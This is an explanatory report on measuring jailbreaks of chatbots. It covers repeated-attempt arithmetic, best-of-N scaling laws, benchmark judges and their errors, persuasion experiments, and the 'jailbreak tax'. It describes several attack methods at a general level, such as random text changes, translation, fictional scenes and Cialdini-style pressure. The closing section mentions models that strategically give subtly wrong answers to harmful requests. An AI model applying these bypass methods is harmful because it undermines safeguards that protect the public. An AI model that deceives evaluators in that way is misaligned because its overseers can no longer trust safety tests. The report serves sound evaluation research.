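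*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, no single version of a model can meet both an exact safety requirement and an exact usefulness requirement. The proof does not show how close a model could come to meeting both.

Some proofs favour the defender. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers, came with a formal guarantee, but it assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change, which is rarely true. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and estimates that rate from two kinds of automated attack. The resulting guarantee is more believable, but its accuracy against a different attack depends on how well those estimates apply to it.

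### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each try at a forbidden request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When requests differ in p, the expected attack success rate after k tries is the average of this expression over the requests.

The averaging makes a large difference. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 0.509% of single tries. Every request to the first has that same chance of success, while for the second, 90% of requests have a 0.01% chance and the other 10% have a 5% chance.

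| Tries per request | All requests alike | Most hard, some easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509% | 0.509% |
| 100 | 40% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 19% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 67% |

A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish these chatbots. For a given average success rate on a single attempt, repeated attempts get the most requests through when all requests are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the easy requests succeed early and the rest take many more attempts.

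The same uncertainty affects published figures, such as GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% failure rate in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If every request had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model on each try, 83% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 tries. If 8.5% of requests always worked and the rest never did, the figure after 20 tries would still be 8.5%.

An attacker who wants one particular answer cares about the success rate for that request, not the average across all requests. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the first success takes 20 tries on average. At 0.01%, it takes 10,000, which a script can easily make if nobody intervenes.

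The formula does not account for the possibility that someone monitoring the product will intervene. If each failed try carries a 1% risk that the company closes the account, the user has about an 84% chance of getting the easy answer before losing the account, but only about a 1% chance of getting the hard one. Account monitoring is therefore most useful when the model already resists well, though its effect lasts only until the user opens another account.

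### How success grows with the number of tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on the leading models of that year. Each of 159 harmful requests was sent up to 10,000 times, with random changes to how the text looked. The attack eventually succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of those to GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% within 100 tries, whereas asking once in plain words worked for 0.6%. The random changes contributed to the increase along with the repetition. After 500 tries on GPT-4o, the altered requests had succeeded 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unaltered. Luck also mattered, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

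The growth roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b vary between models. Hughes and colleagues used this to forecast the final success rates from the first 1,000 tries and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

Under the formula above, the chance of failure on any one request shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports both patterns in the same data, exponential for each request and a power law for the average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace the power law to the spread of difficulty across requests. They model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and show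 that the share of very hard requests determines how fast success grows. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points. In their results, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

A single smooth curve doesn't always fit the results of repeated attempts. In the tests in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many never succeeded in 100 tries, a pattern similar to that of the second chatbot in the table.

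*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, June 2026), an analysis from Harvard's Kempner Institute, explains when attack success might grow faster with repeated attempts. In its model, each request has a probability P of drawing a safe answer. The chance that all k answers are safe is the average of P^k across requests, and as k grows, only the requests with the highest P still contribute much to it. If some requests have P arbitrarily close to 1, this chance falls polynomially, as k^(−ν), where ν is larger when such requests are rarer. But a strong attack may push P below some ceiling for every request, which multiplies the formula by an exponential factor, e^(−μk), where μ is larger when the ceiling is lower. With a ceiling of 99%, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is at most about 1 in 23,000.

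They also built a simplified model, based on the physics of disordered materials, to explain how an attack could do this. In the model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the attack text makes the unsafe clusters more likely. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe if this effect is weak, but none do if it is strong.

They tested the formulas on openly available Llama and OLMo models, with and without two kinds of automated attack. Growth was polynomial without an attack and could become exponential with one. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to polynomial growth even under attack.

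Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the explanation for the change. Any test set has a hardest request, and once the chatbot has complied with all the others, the curve reflects only that request, whose chance of still being refused falls exponentially with more tries. The table's second chatbot follows the same pattern, since once it has complied with the easy requests, the share still refused after k tries is 0.9 × 0.9999^k. In tests of up to 10,000 tries on two small open models, the supposedly fixed exponent kept rising, and the switch to exponential growth came later when the test set was larger.

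We would expect that if the size of the test set caused the switch. It doesn't rule out the Kempner explanation for strong attacks, which could make every request easier and so make the switch happen earlier. Distinguishing between the two explanations would take much larger test sets. Until then, forecasts for far more tries than were actually made deserve little trust.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 200 as a success, 100 tries will produce an apparent bypass on about 39% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Human reviewers found that only 14% of the successes Biroli's main judge had counted on one model were harmful, compared with 79% of those counted by a second judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when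 the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

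## Benchmarks and the attack success rate

Most percentages quoted about jailbreaks come from benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers can run on many models. A benchmark run uses a set of forbidden requests, a set of attacks, a target model and a judge. The tester uses each attack to disguise or reframe each request and sends the result to the target, and the judge decides whether the answer counts as a bypass. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of requests, that the judge counts as successes.

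The lists of requests are fairly short. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 along with an early automated attack. AdvBench contains 520 requests, but many later studies use only 50 of them to avoid near-duplicates. HarmBench, released in 2024, contains 510. In a test with 50 requests, each extra success adds two percentage points to the rate.

### Counting attempts or requests

Suppose a tester makes K attempts at each of n requests. Let J(i, t) be 1 if the judge counts attempt t at request i as a success, and 0 if not. The two versions of the rate are:

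ASR per attempt = (1/nK) × the sum of J(i, t) over all requests and attempts

ASR per request = (1/n) × the number of requests with J(i, t) = 1 for at least one attempt

The rate per request is never lower than the rate per attempt, and with K attempts at each request, it can be up to K times as high. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per request is 5% if all 50 successes come from five requests, but 50% if 50 different requests succeed once each.

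Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates per attempt with success rates per request. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence applied six fixed templates to each of 7,826 requests and sent the results to Claude Opus 4.8. A fixed template is a ready-made disguise, such as a code or a role-play scene, that doesn't change in response to the model. Of the 46,956 attempts, 80 (0.17%) succeeded. Those successes could have come from as few as 14 requests or as many as 80, so between 0.18% and 1.0% of requests succeeded at least once.

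Franco contrasts the templates' 0.17% success rate with 8.5% for an automated search that keeps rewriting the request. But the 8.5% figure counts a whole search as one attempt, and a search can send the model many prompts. Per request, the search did at least eight times as well as the templates, though perhaps not 50 times as well, which is the ratio between the published rates.

### From refusal phrases to graded answers

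The first automated judges looked for set phrases. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the expressions on a list of typical refusals. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it counts gibberish or a change of subject as a success. It can also miss successful attacks. In a sample of confirmed bypasses of a newer model, Franco found that about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, an objection or a lesson, then supplied the forbidden content.

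HarmBench included a language model trained to classify whether or not a response showed the forbidden behaviour. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, provided a shared framework for comparing attacks under the same conditions. Neither benchmark settled how useful a response had to be to count as a successful attack.

Souly and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with StrongREJECT, which grades the answer. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the published formula, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness:

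score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest marks for both qualities. An answer with top marks for both scores 1. The tester has to choose a cut-off to turn these scores into an ASR. If success means a score above 0.5, an answer with marks of 3 and 3 fails at exactly 0.5, and one with marks of 4 and 3 passes at 0.625.

This excludes most gibberish, but a convincing recipe that wouldn't work could still get full marks. Finding out whether answers obtained through a bypass are any good requires a different kind of experiment.

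### How much the choice of judge matters

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests and three ways of judging success. One attack translates the request into less common languages. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the refusal-phrase check, the highest rate of the eight. When a language model judged the same cases using StrongREJECT's instructions, only 4 counted as successes (2.7%), the lowest rate of the eight.

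Much of this difference comes from answers that neither refused nor helped. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

The judges differed in more than strictness, so readers can't easily adjust for the choice of judge. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, put the success rate at 62.7% for the translation attack and 0% for an attack based on fictional scenes. The StrongREJECT-style judge put the rate for fictional scenes at 37.3%. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% when judged by refusal phrases, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the StrongREJECT-style judge.

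Nobody had checked that last judge against human labels for this use. It was also not independent of the attacks, because the same model wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack and then ranked that attack first.

To find out which judge is right, someone has to label answers by hand. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, 2026) labelled 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, after removing obvious refusals. They counted an answer as a success only if it understood the user's intent and gave a complete, clear and relevant response. They measured how often each judge was right (accuracy), what share of its reported successes were real (precision), and what share of the real successes it found (recall).

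| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| HarmBench, prompted version | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |

An accuracy of about 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack failed in 78% of the answers. One of the judges tested never reported a success and was still right 78% of the time. StrongREJECT was only slightly more accurate, and it missed about three quarters of the real successes. JailbreakRadar found nearly all of them, mostly by counting any willing answer as a success.

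Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, first removes anything in an answer unrelated to the original request, such as the story or disguise the attack added, and then judges what remains. This seems sensible, and leaving out parts of the process made the results worse. But the comparison favours JailMeter, because Huang and colleagues chose the definition of success, labelled the answers by it and built JailMeter to apply it. A tester who also wanted to count partial help with a dangerous task would need different labels.

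StrongREJECT's low recall suggests that the 2.7% for the translation attack may be too low. If the judge also missed three quarters of the successes there, the attack succeeded in about 16 of 150 cases, or roughly 10%, which is still far below 96%.

### Why small errors matter more for a well-defended model

Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading rate when real successes are rare. Suppose a target gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are real bypasses, so the true rate is 2%. A judge that catches 90% of real successes finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures, it adds 49 false successes. The tester reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%, and about 73% of them are false.

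In general, the reported rate is

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would report 47.5%, and only about 5% of the successes it counted would be false. A judge that was good enough for the easily broken models of 2023 may therefore be nearly useless for a model that rarely fails. It would also make progress harder to see, because if the company cut the true rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.2%.

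Franco reduced this problem by having a second set of judges check the attempts that the first judge had flagged as successful. For one attack on Opus 4.8, the second set confirmed only 15.5% of them. The published success rate for that attack is 7.7%, but it would have been about 49% if only the first judge had been used.

### The number of attempts and the system prompt

A fair comparison of two attacks also gives each the same number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% on one model, and the fictional-scene attack scored 32%. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scene attack got one answer per request. The fictional-scene attack scored 66% when allowed five answers, and the rewriting attack scored 16% when cut to a single search.

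This reversal shows that a ranking of attacks means little unless the tester states how much effort went into each one. It does not show that the fictional scene is the better attack. A single search has fewer starting points as well as fewer tries, and rewriting uses extra computing that a count of answers leaves out. The researchers also ran each version only once.

The attack success rate also depends on the target's system prompt. Benchmarks usually test a model with no system prompt or a standard one, not with a developer's own. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or agreeable. None of these instructions mentioned safety. The success rate rose from 2% to 58% on a Llama 2 model, the most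 extreme case, and fell from 54% to 2% on a Llama 3.1 model.

Park and colleagues tested three attacks on seven models, and in 18 of the 21 combinations at least one personality raised the attack success rate above the default. This count is much weaker evidence of an effect than the size of the largest changes, because chance alone would produce a similar count. With six conditions and no real effect, the default would have the highest rate only about one time in six, so we would expect some personality to beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations.

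No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The conscientious one produced the 56-point rise, but on the same model added only 4 points with a second attack and nothing with a third. Ordinary job descriptions that users had shared online also changed the rate. On another model, with a default rate of 14%, the role of philosophy tutor added 50 points and that of performance engineer subtracted 10. These were all older open models, so the size of the effect on a current product is unknown. A company that tests a model only with its own default instructions could still miss a weakness in a customer's product.

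*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the attack success rate alone is too narrow a measure. An attack can have a high rate in one test and fail to repeat it, and two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences. The paper proposes seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. Using them would make assessments more complete, but would also give companies more figures to choose from when advertising a model.

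### Automated attacks on Claude models

Few independent benchmark results cover models as recent as Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the three Anthropic models Franco tested. The 7,826 requests in Franco's test covered ten categories, from cybersecurity and child safety to trademark misuse and financial advice. An open model with its refusals removed ran the attacks that needed an attacker, with no human expert involved. Five judges, each from a different company, then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

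| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewritten versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% (part of the set) | 4.70% (part of the set) | not run |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco counted 1,315 confirmed bypasses of Opus 4.8, 620 of Fable 5 and 1,282 of Fable 5.1. The last total comes from only two kinds of attack, so it can't be compared with the others. On the two attacks that all three models faced, the combined success rates were 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest model.

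That ranking may partly reflect a better attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a better attacker would have done better in every area, whereas Fable 5.1 was much weaker than Fable 5 against persuasion and stronger on child safety. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain with the same attacker, and nobody has rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the new one.

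The rates also depend on the voting rule. If one vote out of five had been enough, the combined rate for Opus 4.8 would have been 10.39%, and Opus 4.8 would have ranked below Fable 5.1. If all five judges had to agree, the rate would have been 1.37%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the answers it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed practically everything, so the panel of five is a clear improvement. However, the panel reviewed only the answers that the first judge had flagged, so it could not recover bypasses that the first judge missed.

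Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model did answer, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against the search came largely from declining to engage. But an empty reply is still a failed attempt for an attacker, so the original rates are a better guide to how often an attacker would succeed. The adjusted rates also cover a different set of prompts for each model, because the two models did not answer the same ones.

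The models were weak in different areas. The search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and on about 1% or less for the two Fable models. Fable 5.1's worst result was on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts in the two shared attacks succeeded. A hospital or a software company cannot tell from a single average which model is safer for its purposes. The average also counts a trademark violation the same as working malicious software.

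### MLCommons' resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to separate the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary faults. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the consortium's draft jailbreak benchmark. Testers first send a model 1,200 plain requests in 12 hazard categories and measure the share of acceptable answers. They then send the same requests in several disguised versions, using widely known attacks. The fall in the share of acceptable answers is called the "resilience gap".

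Across 39 text models with openly published weights, whose names MLCommons withheld, the share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. All 39 did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. The grades are mostly relative to a reference model, so "Good" means roughly as good as comparable systems, not safe in any absolute sense.

On a sample of 921 labelled items, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers and missed 17.1% of violating ones. Goel and colleagues chose it because the alternatives were worse, and because they preferred false alarms to missed violations. If those error rates applied to all answers given under attack, the reported violation rate of 39.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%.

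The researchers measured the judge's error rates on disguised requests, and the same rates cannot apply to plain ones. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of acceptable answers would report at least 29.7% violations even for a perfect model, yet this one reported only 20.1% on plain requests. It probably makes fewer mistakes on those. Some of the resilience gap may therefore come from the judge's extra mistakes on disguised requests, and the models may have held up better than the published figures suggest.

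MLCommons says the error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions. It planned a finished version of the benchmark for early 2026, but in June its website still listed it as a draft.

### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

HarmBench and MLCommons' draft both judge a model on its answer to a single message, but real users can keep talking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI both ways, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

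| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The two Grok rows show the same model with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning halved its failure rate in longer conversations. Someone using a product built on Grok might be unable to tell which setting the developer chose.

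Conley and Chang conclude that a good result on single prompts does not predict a good result in conversation. The models' ranking did change a great deal between the two, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. The Amazon Nova models did much better in conversation, which is odd because an attacker with several turns could always begin with the single prompt that works. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of tests differed in difficulty or subject as well as in length.

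The absolute rates also have limitations. Cisco picked some of the prompts because they were known to work often, and it tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. Conley and Chang used Cisco's success labels without rechecking them. They acknowledge most of these limitations and warn that the rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

News coverage tends to omit such warnings. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* also includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". In Cisco's report, that is the rate for one model, Grok without reasoning, over all the longer conversations, including attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions. Readers of the headline would naturally take it as the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

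### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A low attack success rate on a public benchmark is poor evidence that a determined person would fail. The company that makes the model can see the requests and the best-known attacks, and may have trained the model to refuse them. It may have done so without intending to cheat, since published attacks are obvious material for safety training. For this reason, MLCommons keeps a hidden set of requests for its main safety benchmark. Its draft jailbreak benchmark instead uses public requests and keeps the attacks secret.

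A benchmark also averages over attacks, even though an attacker can pick the best one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the eight attacks on Llama 2 had an average success rate of 10% by the StrongREJECT-style judge, but the best reached 30%. Someone who tried all eight would have succeeded on at least 30% of the requests. Adding weak attacks to a benchmark lowers the average without making the model safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their score has this weakness and say that it does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

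Most importantly, fixed attacks do not adapt to the defence. This is probably the main reason the templates in Franco's tests had so little success against Opus 4.8 and the search had much more. If Franco had used only the templates, the model would have looked almost unbreakable. The search used a modest open model as its attacker and only three rounds of rewriting, so a skilled person with more time might do better still.

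A low attack success rate can also come from a model's lack of ability. When Huang and colleagues retested 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, some of the smaller models resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the attack and gave muddled or irrelevant answers instead. A more capable successor might understand the same attack.

### Whether new jailbreak papers teach anything

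Some researchers think the pursuit of higher success rates has become a distraction. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a large machine-learning conference, compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small score improvements. It argues that researchers already know role-play and encodings can get past refusals, so another fictional scene that works 5% more often teaches them nothing about why safeguards fail. It points out that people still test defences with the attack Zou and colleagues published in 2023, not the many slightly better versions that followed.

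The essay recommends testing attacks on systems that their makers claim are robust, or on new kinds of product such as agents. It also argues that there is no point in showing that a small change defeats the latest patch.

The retests by Huang and colleagues partly support this complaint. Several attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported, often because the rewritten request had drifted from the original and the model answered a different, less harmful question. At least some of the competition for higher rates has therefore rewarded attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

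Colleagues of the essay's author replied that incremental work trains people and builds knowledge that may lead to something better. The author largely agreed, but thought the same people could learn as much from more promising problems. The essay is about what is worth publishing, so it doesn't imply that a company can ignore a minor variation. If a new fictional scene gets dangerous help from a product in use today, the company needs to know, even if the finding isn't interesting as research.

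Another reply was that systems are becoming harder to break. The author accepted this, but attributed most of the progress to closed products with many components, not to the models themselves becoming robust. If so, benchmarks that test the model alone will miss much of the improvement. Outsiders can test the whole product, but they can't easily tell which component blocked an attack.

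## Experiments on persuasion and on the usefulness of bypassed answers

Specialists write most benchmark attacks, and benchmarks count bypasses without measuring whether the answers would help anyone. Experiments have addressed both gaps. Some compare the same request with and without ordinary social pressure, to test how much a user with no technical skill can change a chatbot's response. Others measure whether bypassed answers are correct, or whether people accomplish more with a chatbot than without one.

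### Ordinary persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven principles of persuasion, such as appealing to an authority or getting someone to agree to something small first. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone, and they ran every prompt 1,000 times. Over 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. According to *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

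Both requests were mild. An insult is harmless to someone who asked for it, and pharmacies sell lidocaine creams. The model also complied a third of the time without any persuasion, so OpenAI had evidently not trained it to refuse such requests very firmly.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with newer models and harder requests. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before answering, how to make six substances from US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

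| Principle | Insult, 2025: control | Insult, 2025: persuasion | Drugs, 2026: control | Drugs, 2026: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
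| Social proof (others do it) | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a shared bond) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

In 2025, compliance with the same insult request ranged from 2% to 90% across the seven control prompts, a wider gap than any persuasion principle produced, so incidental wording evidently matters a great deal. Each principle also had only one pair of prompts per request. Running a prompt hundreds of times measures that prompt precisely, but doesn't show how, for example, a different appeal to authority would perform. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against ranking the principles by these results. The general finding that persuasion affects compliance is more secure, because all seven pairs moved in the same direction in both studies. If persuasion made no difference, that would happen in any one study less than 1% of the time.

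Commitment had the largest effect in 2026, and without it the average rise would have been about 12 points instead of 16. This effect may not be persuasion in the usual sense. The model had already answered a similar, easier question in the same conversation, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts. The control conversation in the published example had no earlier exchange, so the experiment can't show whether the effect came from a drive for consistency or from simple imitation.

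### Whether newer models resist better

The rise was 39 points in 2025 and 16 points in 2026. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the insult, the easier request in the first study. The second explanation doesn't fit Schneier's figures very well, since the rise for lidocaine was almost as large as for the insult. But the drugs, prompts and scoring all changed between the studies, and nobody ran the newer models with reasoning switched off, so it is unknown how much reasoning contributed.

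Other research suggests that reasoning helps models resist pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns, and most resisted significantly better than ordinary chat models. Misleading suggestions worked on all nine, while the effect of social pressure varied by model.

Meincke and colleagues chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because an effect is easiest to detect there. The 2026 compliance rates therefore do not measure how often chatbots help with dangerous requests. Persuasion might hardly change how often a model complies with a request it normally refuses 99.9% of the time. All three models were also smaller, cheaper versions from their makers.

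The effect of persuasion may be modest compared with asking again. If every request had a 35.3% chance of success on each try, asking twice in the control wording would succeed at least once 58% of the time, a higher rate than a single persuasive prompt achieved. Persuasion may matter more when it is automated. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) set four reasoning models to persuade nine widely used chatbots and concluded that this makes jailbreaking inexpensive for non-experts. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used models to persuade other leading models to write essays that those models refuse when asked directly.

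In the 2026 drug study, full compliance meant the answer gave a substantive procedure with details such as quantities and temperatures. The judge did not have to establish that the procedure would work.

### What a bypass costs in accuracy

It is hard to test whether bomb-making instructions are any good. Few people have the expertise, and building the bomb is out of the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They did this in some tests with an instruction in the system prompt and in others with extra training. They then used eight attacks to get past the refusals, and compared the answers with those of the same model before anyone had restricted it. They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

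jailbreak tax = (unrestricted accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / unrestricted accuracy

The second accuracy figure includes only questions that the bypassed model answered, so the tax is separate from the attack success rate. An attack that rarely works has no tax if the answers it does produce are all correct.

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. A 92% loss would take a model that normally answers 94% of the questions correctly down to about 8%. The most damaging attack used another AI model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and translation into other languages could also greatly reduce accuracy. Three attacks had little effect on accuracy: cancelling the restriction in the system prompt, retraining the model to answer, and filling the prompt with many examples of a compliant assistant. An ordinary chatbot user can try only the last, because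 the others require access to the system prompt or the model itself. In one biology test, filling the prompt with examples got past the refusal less than 20% of the time.

An attack's success rate had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy, so a benchmark that reports only success rates can rank a less useful attack above a more useful one. Suppose an unrestricted model answers 90% of questions correctly. An attack that gets past 95% of refusals but reduces accuracy by nine-tenths yields correct answers to about 9% of the questions. Another that gets past only 20% of refusals, with no loss of accuracy, yields correct answers to 18%.

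Refusals that researchers add for an experiment may differ from a company's own, so Nikolić and colleagues also took mathematics problems and reworded them to mention bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to solve these. Because the strange wording itself might cause mistakes, they compared the model's bypassed answers with its answers to versions about unicorns and magic potions. The largest loss of accuracy was 26%, much less than 92% but still substantial.

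Multiple-choice tests understate how much a bypass degrades a model's answers, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. A model that normally scores 79% would still score about 25% if the bypass left it guessing on every question, a loss of only about 68% of its accuracy.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise companies against counting on the jailbreak tax as a further safeguard. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology questions. Performance fell by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest, at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

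Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared small, medium and large Llama models, probably because they tested different attacks. Most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and weaker models lost accuracy largely because they couldn't decode it. None of the 28 jailbreaks needs another AI model to rewrite the request, the most damaging method in the earlier study. Even a more capable model can't recover details that a rewrite has dropped from the question.

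Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that take more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on their most demanding set of questions and 12.0% on the set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Such losses may still hinder someone who needs a jailbroken agent to complete a project, but barely affect someone who wants a fact.

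Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages describe how much of the model's performance an attacker would keep after a bypass, not how likely a bypass is. Zhu and colleagues also had to assume that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

### False answers that pass for bypasses

That assumption could fail if a model answers harmful questions differently on purpose. Bypassed answers can also be wrong by accident. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, or content the model had made up. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless, even when the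 models could have refused.

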